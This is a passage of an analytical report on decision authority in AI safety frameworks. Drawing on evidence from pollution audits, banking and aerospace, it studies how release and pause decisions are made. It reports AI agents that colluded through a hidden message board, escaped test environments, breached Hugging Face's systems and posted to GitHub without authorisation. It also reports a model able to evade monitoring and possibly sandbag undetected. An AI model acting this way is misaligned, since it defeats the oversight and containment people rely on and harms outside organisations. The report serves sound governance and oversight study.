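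Most other large developers specify who decides more precisely than Google does but less precisely than Anthropic. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR says that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI describe some oversight, but it says the same of Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which has no governance section. A reviewer who checked only whether a framework describes oversight would therefore miss the difference between one that names an executive and one that refers to an unnamed function.

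The table covers the four companies' 2025 frameworks, which they may have revised since METR's comparison that December. Each row describes one version of a framework, so it cannot show whether authority has shifted.

| Framework | Who prepares or reviews the evidence | Who approves a release | How closely it identifies the decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | By seniority only |
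| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Staff, who submit assessments and a recommendation | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | By role, with delegation |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Evaluators, who report to the development team's senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel | Senior leadership | By role for receiving reports, by seniority for approval |
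| xAI, Risk Management Framework | "Risk owners" for particular areas of risk | Nobody specified | By area of risk, and not for releases |

Microsoft describes the decider most precisely, but letting that person delegate weakens the description. An executive officer could delegate a release decision to an independent safety specialist or to a manager who wants to ship the product, and either choice would comply with the framework. OpenAI's chief executive can similarly name a designee. Delegation makes sense for routine decisions, since a senior executive who reviewed every release would have little time for the difficult ones. A framework could limit the risk by barring delegation to anyone responsible for the launch, or by requiring the company to record who decided.

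At Amazon, the senior vice president in charge of developing a model is among those who receive the report that it has crossed a threshold. This makes sense because the development team will have to strengthen the safeguards. But if the same executive also takes part in the leadership's decision on release, that person both manages the project and helps to control it. Phrases such as "senior leadership" and Meta's "leadership team" do not specify whether this happens. Either company could add the head of development to the deciding group, or remove them from it, without revising its framework.

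## How decision authority has worked in practice at AI developers

Safety frameworks show, at most, who has the authority to decide. To find out whether the decision-makers used it, outsiders have to rely on court testimony, former employees, incident reports and company announcements. The cases below come mainly from OpenAI, where a lawsuit, a security breach and several governance disputes have made some internal decisions public.

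### The Deployment Safety Board

Before either company published a framework, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that, as he understood it, Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout once it learned of the tests. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them in advance.

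Microsoft went ahead alone, and the board could not have objected without knowing about it. It is less clear why the board did not intervene afterward. Its members may have examined the tests and found them acceptable, or they may have thought that interrupting a product already in use would be too disruptive.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether OpenAI's board had to review the model. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that Altman told Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need board review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying this. The account relies on recollections of private conversations, so it may reflect a misunderstanding. If it is accurate, the board's right to block a model mattered less than the power to decide which models the board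 reviewed.

Hagey also reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for documents to prove this and found that the safety board had approved only one. The directors were entitled to oversee management, but they learned of the problem only because Toner asked.

### Two formal requests for a delay

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), has given the best public evidence that an oversight body at the company has used its power. Testifying in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain. He added that the company had not pushed back when the committee exercised its authority.

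This shows that the committee has some influence. But in the published excerpt, Kolter did not name the models or say when the committee made the requests, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asks only for delays they find easy to accept. Kolter also had some reason to present his own committee's work favorably, although he was testifying in court.

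The number of delays is also hard to interpret without the number of reviews. Two formal delays would be one in five if the committee had reviewed ten models, but only one in thirty if it had reviewed sixty. Even a low rate could be appropriate if staff had fixed most problems before the committee saw them.

Perhaps more informatively, Kolter also testified that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had delayed a model. The right to be informed, normally the weakest of the six, apparently worked much like a right to block, because the review could not finish until the company had answered. This works only if the company waits for the review before launching and the committee knows what to ask. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any dedicated staff to help them.

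### Decisions around the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop its tests before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The table is based on the company's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who acted, by OpenAI's account | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | "An internal team" | Whether the team told anyone who could stop the runs |
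| June 27 | An evaluation continued after a security alert | On-call response staff "advised" that stopping it was not required | Who, if anyone, made a decision based on that advice |
| July 5 and 6 | OpenAI took a compromised service offline and repaired it | Incident responders and the leaders above them | Why the leaders did not know about the message board |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | Nobody specified | Who approved the restart and what they knew |
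| July 19 and 20 | OpenAI began stopping evaluation runs and contacted Hugging Face | Nobody specified | Who gave the order |

The most revealing decision came on June 27, when the evaluation continued even though responders had traced suspicious network activity to agents that were using the message board service both to communicate and to move through the network. They had much of the information they needed to be worried.

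OpenAI wrote that the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff "determined" that it did not need to be stopped. This may just be a journalist's paraphrase, but the right to advise is different from the right to decide. If the staff only gave advice, someone OpenAI has not identified was responsible for the decision. If nobody else considered the question, the staff in effect made the decision by giving that advice.

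The information also did not reach the people with more authority. On July 5 and 6, more than a week after responders had found the message board, its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. They dealt with the problems they could see, an outage and a compromised administrator account, and evaluations resumed the next day. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the leaders had formal authority over the response but much less real authority, because they did not know what their own staff had already found.

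The leaders might have made the same decision even if they had been better informed. They had blocked the known routes out of the test environment, and on July 8 the agents began exploiting a separate flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. But they would also have known that the agents were cooperating and looking for ways out, a good reason to expect another attempt.

It is not known whether the SSC could have intervened or had any reason to. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's approval right, whose terms are unpublished, may not cover internal evaluations. After the breach, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that the committee was overseeing the company's review and receiving regular briefings on new security controls and their impact. The company also planned to go over the completed review with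 the committee and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). None of this shows whether the committee changed anything the executives wanted to do.

An earlier decision, about monitoring, may have mattered as much as the one on June 27. OpenAI's automated monitoring of models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered riskier. Somebody therefore judged that existing protections were good enough for these tests. That judgment amounts to a safeguard determination, but OpenAI has not said whether it went to the SAG.

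In another case, OpenAI did pause a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. It described the pause the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). So people at the company had the power to stop a model and were willing to use it. The outcomes might have differed because different people handled the two cases, or because an unauthorized public post is harder to dismiss than odd traffic on an internal network.

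OpenAI's August rule requires staff to pause an activity unless they can quickly rule out a real violation. In June, they apparently needed a reason to stop one. The rule would probably have changed the June decision, but not who made it. Responders to the June 27 alert confirmed the activity and found its source, so the alert was not false. If OpenAI had classed the activity as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the same people would have had to stop the evaluation.

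OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, is unlikely to provide an independent account of the June decision. OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

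### The disputed break-up of the Preparedness team

At the end of July, while OpenAI was still investigating the breach, it reportedly broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, summarizing the *Financial Times*). Senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

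OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both sides seem to agree that the work was divided by subject among senior staff, but disagree about whether a team still existed.

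This may have shifted authority, but it required no change to the Preparedness Framework, because the team had no formal role in it. If the same people kept preparing the same evidence for the SAG, no important authority moved. If separate subject leads now submit their own evidence, Jain, or whoever combines their work, may have gained considerable influence over what the SAG sees. A combined team might also be more likely to notice when two moderate risks make each other worse.

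On August 7, about a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the *Financial Times* was right, OpenAI made its most serious capability determination so far just after reorganizing the people who supplied the evidence. Its conclusion was cautious, so there is no sign in this case that the reorganization made OpenAI less willing to recognize a dangerous capability.

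### Who judged Astra

OpenAI acted on Astra before it was certain. It paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks after the breach and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it designated Astra as Critical. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but did not say who had decided they were sufficient to restart the run.

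OpenAI's system card for the release is more specific than its earlier announcement. According to OpenAI, an internal report informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. This matches the framework's procedure. The card attributes the capability determination only to "we", and its account of who approved the safeguards does not mention the SSC, which could have required more protection or stopped the release.

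The evidence could have supported a different answer to both questions. On capability, OpenAI relied partly on Astra's success against a hardened browser and operating system. But Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader of the Critical threshold could have concluded that Astra did not meet it. OpenAI chose the reading that imposed stronger requirements on itself, even though it wanted to release the model.

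The evidence on safeguards might have led a more cautious decision-maker to wait. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. In the limited time it had, the institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors would work when Astra acts as an agent. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming in tests. However, Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting restrictions. In simulated versions of the hacking evaluation behind the breach, the earlier model tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Reasonable people could weigh these findings differently, particularly since OpenAI had published no safeguard standard for a Critical model.

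The staff who score the tests also have some influence over the outcome. OpenAI used four evaluations to judge whether Astra should count as High for biological and chemical risks. Astra refused many questions because of its safety training, so OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating its abilities. This changed the result of one evaluation:

| Evaluation | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
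|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Laboratory protocol questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its raw scores and three after the adjustment. OpenAI treated it as High, and probably would have done so without the adjustment, since it had treated the previous models the same way. But in a closer case, whoever chose the scoring rule could decide whether a model counted as High before the question reached the SAG. The adjustment is deliberately cautious, and OpenAI could drop it without changing the threshold's wording or any named body's rights.

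### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This is good evidence that safety results can stop a commercially important release at OpenAI, but weak evidence about who stopped it. Jain explained the decision publicly, and OpenAI had said in August that the research leaders for dangerous capabilities reported to her. She may have made the decision herself or recommended it to the chief executive. The SSC could also have requested a third formal delay. Who decided matters for predicting the next case, because a chief executive's decision depends on how that person weighs safety against revenue, while the committee's power to impose a decision would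 survive a change of chief executive.

The reported reason was also that the model failed to meet a standard for behavior, not that it crossed a new capability threshold. Whoever sets that standard and decides whether a model meets it can therefore hold back a release even if no capability threshold changes.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to Not For Private Gain, models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, so people at those companies had to make similar decisions about when to stop a test and whom to tell.

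In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as a precaution. It had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could not rule this out. Under the policy then in force, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy's burden of proof worked as intended, but the case does not show whether either official would act independently, because nothing in the company's announcement suggests that they disagreed.

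Google's decision in September 2026 to restrict access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, is harder to interpret. The decision was substantial and presumably cost Google some sales. But Google's framework does not specify who makes such decisions, so an outsider cannot tell whether whoever had formal authority made this one or someone else stepped in.

### Decisions that leave no record

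These cases are not a representative sample. The public learned about the India tests because a former employee spoke, about the SSC's delays because of a lawsuit, and about the June 27 decision because the agents later attacked another company. Former employees and lawsuits tend to reveal conflicts, and breaches reveal mistakes. Companies have more reason to announce decisions that make them look careful, such as OpenAI's pause in August. The public rarely hears about the many occasions when someone reviewed a model, found nothing alarming and approved it, or about those when a worried employee persuaded a manager to wait.

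A breach also makes earlier decisions look worse than they may have been. On-call staff might have let a hundred evaluations continue after similar alerts and been right in all but one case. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such alerts there were. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company's technical report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees. Without that reasoning, it is hard to tell whether the decision to let the evaluation continue was careless or was made carefully and turned out badly.

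Even a complete record of one decision would not show what a different decision-maker would have done. The release of Astra implies that OpenAI's leadership thought the remaining risk was low enough, but it does not show whether the SSC, a government agency or a different chief executive would have agreed. Similarly, if the SAG recommended the release and the leadership approved it, the approval would not show whether the leadership examined the evidence independently or simply followed the recommendation. To distinguish independent agreement from deference, OpenAI would need to have several people judge the same evidence separately and record their answers before discussing it.

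## Experiments, statistical studies and accident inquiries from other fields

Researchers in other fields have tested how different people, or the same people in different roles, apply the same standard. The strongest of these tests is a randomized experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have an outside auditor visit three times a year, measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports high emissions may lose a customer. Safeguards include a limit of three consecutive years with the same audit firm and the threat of decertification for false reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors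 were probably skipping measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to a new auditing arrangement. Under this arrangement, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The legal limits on emissions and the regulator's power to punish plants did not change.

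Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of the plants under the old arrangement. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports in both groups with measurements that were close to the truth.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor and a central fund paid |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
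| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than engineers found a pollutant within its limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old arrangement, 7% of the auditors' particle readings were above the limit, compared with 59% of the engineers' readings. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants where the researchers had assigned it than at its other plants. The improvement therefore did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors. The same firms applied the same limits but reported different results depending on who chose them, paid them and checked their work.

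The effect on pollution was smaller. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop in water pollutants. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

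The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because they had good reason to fear an honest report, while the others had little reason to change. The regulator warned plants that they faced closure, or ordered their utilities disconnected, in more than 70% of cases when emissions were over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases when they were just above it. By analogy, giving an AI developer more independent evaluators would do little for safety if the executives who read the results rarely acted on them.

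The experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. But every auditor in the new arrangement became eligible for it at the same time, so the evidence for its effect is not experimental. Duflo and colleagues also expect the parts to reinforce each other. Surprise checks alone, for example, would be a weak incentive if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers.

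The Gujarat experiment tested its changes as a package, so its result is hard to apply to a single edit in a safety framework. The right to approve external reviewers, which Anthropic's trust gained, resembles the first part of that package. The experiment does not show how much that right achieves without independent payment and repeat measurements.

The plants lost the right to choose and pay the person who measured their emissions, but the regulator kept every right over the final decision. In safety framework terms, the power of appointment changed, which can happen without moving any of the six decision rights. A reviewer who checked only those rights could therefore miss the kind of change for which there is the best experimental evidence.

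The Gujarat limits were also much more precise than most capability thresholds. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, yet auditors still reported false results. A precise threshold evidently offers little protection when the people who measure against it depend on the company. But precision made the false reports easy to detect, because engineers could repeat a measurement within days. Nobody can check in the same way whether it is "plausible" that automation explains a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

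### How a role changes sincere judgments

A Gujarat auditor who reported a measurement without taking it presumably knew the report was unreliable. Evaluators at an AI developer are more likely to be honest people with ambiguous evidence, so it matters more whether their role can change what they actually believe.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) first tested this on 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules did not give a clear answer. Half were told that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second group.

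The difference is modest, but the intervention was also modest. The auditors had no real client and no fee at stake, and they did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had good reason to be on guard, since they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and many had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a scandal.

The cases had no agreed answers, so this experiment cannot show which group judged better. The auditors' own valuations also favored whoever had supposedly hired them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

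In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters their own estimates of the company's value. Each agent earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. The agents now had a reason to be accurate and no reason to favor their clients.

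The sellers' agents still gave an average private estimate of $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents gave $9.8 million. Both groups knew that their roles had influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

The agents' pay did not significantly affect this bias, and even those on a fixed fee leaned toward their clients. In a third experiment, the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients, which also made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients appeared less biased than the others, but this could have been chance. Each experiment had only 56 agents across six groups, so neither can rule out a moderate effect of money or friendship.

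The agents in these experiments disagreed about the facts, whereas the two deciders in the earlier Heron calculation agreed on the probability and differed only in their cutoffs. Suppose Heron's advisory group would estimate the probability at 0.15 if it answered to the board and at 0.09 if it answered to the head of product. With a cutoff of 0.10, the same members would hold Heron under the board and release it under the head of product.

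Because the researchers assigned people their roles, the experiments also support distinguishing a change in a role from a change in who holds it. If a developer moved its safety officer from the board's staff to the product division, the officer's judgments might change even if nobody applied pressure or acted in bad faith.

The Gujarat results seem more optimistic, since auditors there became much more truthful under better incentives, but both findings can be right. Surprise checks and accuracy bonuses discourage people from reporting what they know to be false or haven't bothered to measure. Someone who sincerely believes a biased estimate isn't knowingly misreporting, and a reward for accuracy helps only if that person can tell in which direction to correct the estimate and by how much. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts'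 figure, but only 25% were right.

The size of the effect at an AI developer is less clear. The participants in the second and third experiments were mostly young people doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. Experienced evaluators have professional reputations, colleagues who argue with them and months to study a model. But they also spend years in their roles and may own shares in the company, which could strengthen the bias.

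### Risk officers at banks

Banks are more like AI developers than pollution auditors are, because banks employ their own risk staff and have to weigh the profit from an activity against the risk of a rare disaster. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let economists compare banks that had given their risk staff more power with banks that had given them less.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of the strength of a bank's risk management from six measures:

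- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board committee in charge of risk had an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

They measured tail risk, the danger of very large losses, as the average loss on a bank's stock on its worst 5% of trading days in a year.

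Within the same bank, an increase of one standard deviation in the index went with 13% lower tail risk the following year. At an average bank, this would reduce the loss on those worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

Banks with a higher risk management index were more profitable, and their stock returns in normal years did not differ significantly from other banks'. This is some evidence against the worry that powerful risk officers mostly cause needless delay, though a bank's returns are a crude measure of what it gave up for stronger risk management.

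Banks choose their own risk officers, so it is difficult to establish whether a powerful risk officer causes a bank to take fewer risks. A cautious bank may appoint one and also take fewer risks for other reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this in banks that suffered large losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. These banks had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which suggests that the losses did not change their attitude to risk.

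Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanent culture, but not of a change in attitude. For example, a new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year. The researchers therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, because those banks' decisions should not reflect a change in attitude at the bank being studied. The link with lower tail risk remained.

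This helps, but it does not rule out other explanations. Congress removed some restrictions on banks in 1999, and banks of similar size may have responded by entering similar new businesses. Those businesses could have affected the banks' later risks directly, as well as through the power of their risk officers.

The index is also a poor guide to which rights matter. None of its six measures records whether a risk officer could block a trade or to whom the officer reported. Pay and rank are signs of influence, so the index may be closer to Aghion and Tirole's real authority than to formal authority. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, neither was significantly linked to tail risk when each bank was compared with itself over time. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so the title did not distinguish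 careful banks from careless ones.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied whether a bank's performance was related to whom its risk officer reported to. They reasoned that a chief executive who wants growth may have different interests from a risk officer who wants to limit losses. They found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better stock returns and returns on equity between July 2007 and December 2008, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others.

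This is the banking evidence most relevant to decision authority in safety frameworks, but the samples are very small. The researchers had general governance data on 372 banks but knew the reporting lines at only 85. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of those 85 banks and to the chief executive at six.

With seven banks in a group, one unusual bank can change the group's average a lot. Stock returns in the full sample had a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points, so a bank that beat expectations by that much would raise its group's average by about 5 points. The researchers also collected 19 measures of governance, and if none of them mattered, on average about one would still look significant at the 5% level. But they predicted the effect of the reporting line in advance, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

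Selection is a problem here too. The researchers measured governance in 2006, before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines. But unlike Ellul and Yerramilli, they did not use a prediction from similar banks, and a board that wanted direct access to its risk officer may have been more careful in other ways.

Their other findings do not support the idea that more oversight always helps. In the sample of 372 banks, those with a risk officer on the executive board lost about 38% of their stock market value during the crisis, almost exactly as much as those without one. A dedicated risk committee made no significant difference. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ellul and Yerramilli, whose index rates a bank higher if its risk officer has executive rank. Differences between the two samples may explain some of the conflict, since the typical bank among the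 372 was small, with assets of about $1.3 billion.

In regressions by Aebi and colleagues, banks with more independent directors tended to have worse returns during the crisis, as did banks with more directors who had a background in finance, though each relationship was significant in only some of the regressions. Other studies they review also found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis, although at least one found the opposite.

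Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximize shareholders' wealth by taking risks that looked profitable at the time. If so, directors who were independent of the chief executive still shared the interest in taking those risks. Similarly, moving an AI developer's release decision from management to independent directors would add little caution if the directors saw their main duty as protecting the company's lead. OpenAI's directors have a duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Both arrangements are attempts to avoid this problem.

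### Who could waive the rules for the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. NASA's design requirements did not allow foam to come off and hit the shuttle, but this had happened on many earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying.

The requirement had therefore stayed the same on paper while the program's managers accepted more and more exceptions to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies, and would have no responsibility for the program's cost or schedule. The aviation journalist Warwick quoted one board member, Stephen Turcotte,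 on the principle: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The board's proposal resembles Fama and Jensen's separation of those who manage a decision from those who control it. It also draws attention to the authority to make exceptions, which is easy to overlook in a safety framework. Those who hold it can often make a strict rule lenient in practice without changing a threshold. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, two executives could accept interim measures in place of the required safeguards, and OpenAI's advisory group can determine that the company's framework does not cover a model.

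NASA had safety staff, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had failed to speak up and so could not provide the "checks and balances" that were their purpose. It also described a "pattern of acceptance" throughout the organization. An independent body with the right to refuse waivers might have broken this pattern, or it might have gradually come to accept the foam loss as everyone else had.

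An inquiry into one accident cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Hindsight makes each earlier waiver look worse, and other causes contributed. For example, NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, and a well-funded program with the same lines of authority might have studied the foam more carefully.

The shuttle's later record doesn't show whether the reforms worked either. *Columbia* was the second shuttle to be destroyed, and it was lost on the 113th flight. The remaining 22 flights all returned safely, but if the risk per flight had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%. Similarly, a few years without a catastrophe would not show whether an AI developer has a good arrangement for deciding on releases.

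### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Investigators reviewing the aircraft's certification looked closely at who had applied the safety standards.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve some of their companies' work on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually. Under a system that covered Boeing from 2009, the company selected and managed them, and the FAA supervised the company's unit as a whole. This moved the power of appointment from the regulator to the manufacturer but did not change the rules that an aircraft had to meet.

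After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an international panel of aviation regulators reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. Investigators also found that the FAA had not fully understood the flight-control system, which Boeing had made more powerful during development. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that again required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this work.

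Like the Gujarat auditors, the employees judged the work of a company that could affect their careers. They could also lean toward the company without fully realizing it, as the agents in the laboratory did toward their clients. But there was good reason to use them, because they knew the aircraft far better than government engineers did, and in Dessein's theory that kind of gap favors delegation.

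The crashes do not show that FAA engineers would have found the fault if they had reviewed everything themselves. A regulator with too few specialists might have approved the same design more slowly. Manufacturers' employees also approved work on many aircraft that flew safely, and inquiries rarely examine those aircraft.

The strongest parallel for AI developers is that decision-makers lacked information that others had. As Boeing changed its design, different people held different parts of the evidence, and the body with the formal right to refuse the design did not have all of it. Similarly, the OpenAI leaders who responded to problems in early July 2026 did not know what their own staff had discovered about the agents' message board.

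### Comparing the evidence

The studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of changing who judges and in how closely that change resembles one an AI developer might make.

| Evidence | What differed | How well it isolates the effect | Closest change at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose, paid and checked the auditor | Very well for the whole package, but not for its parts | Who selects and pays evaluators |
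| Moore and colleagues | Whose side a person was on | Very well, but in artificial tasks | To whom evaluators or safety staff answer |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Rank and pay of the risk officer, and quality of board oversight | Moderately, because banks chose their own arrangements | General standing of the safety officer |
| Aebi and colleagues | Whether the risk officer reported to the board or the chief executive | Poorly, because of selection and very small groups | Reporting line of the safety officer |
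| *Columbia* inquiry | Nothing, since it examined one program | Poorly, but it traces the decisions in detail | Who may grant exceptions |
| 737 MAX inquiries | Nothing, since they examined one aircraft | Poorly, but they trace the decisions in detail | Letting product staff apply the standard |

The studies with the strongest causal evidence examine tasks least like deciding whether to release a model. Pollution auditors measure a quantity and accountants judge financial records, while an AI developer's leadership has to decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable. The accident inquiries examined such decisions, but without a comparison group.

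The two experiments support the conclusion that people applying the same standard can reach different judgments when their position changes, and that they tend to favor whoever hired them. Both experiments assigned the change of position at random, before the judgments were made. The bank studies and inquiries mostly support the same conclusion, but on their own they could also be explained by careful organizations preferring independent risk staff.

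The evidence is much weaker on whether moving a decision upward improves it. In Gujarat, control went to researchers and a regulator who wanted accurate readings. Bank directors wanted returns for shareholders, and making them more independent of management did not reliably help. The new decision-makers' goals and their ability to check what they are told seem to matter more than their independence from the chief executive.

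There is also little evidence on whether independent reviewers are too cautious. Even under the new arrangement in Gujarat, auditors reported more readings just below the limit than the engineers did, so independence did not seem to make them too strict. But nobody has compared how often independent and dependent reviewers would hold back AI models that turned out to be safe. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. Delaying a frontier model for a month could cost its developer many millions of dollars, and the benefit would be much harder to estimate.

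A developer could improve on this evidence by copying part of the Gujarat design. Each developer releases too few models to learn much from comparing catastrophes under different decision-makers, but each release involves many individual tests. The developer could let an outside body choose a random sample of these tests and repeat them without warning. It could also randomly vary whether the staff who score the results answer to the product team or to the board, which would show whether the reporting line changes the scores. It would be harder to learn whether the reporting line changes the final judgment about risk, because that judgment can't be checked against a second measurement like the engineers'.

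## Rules that treat a change of authority as a safety change

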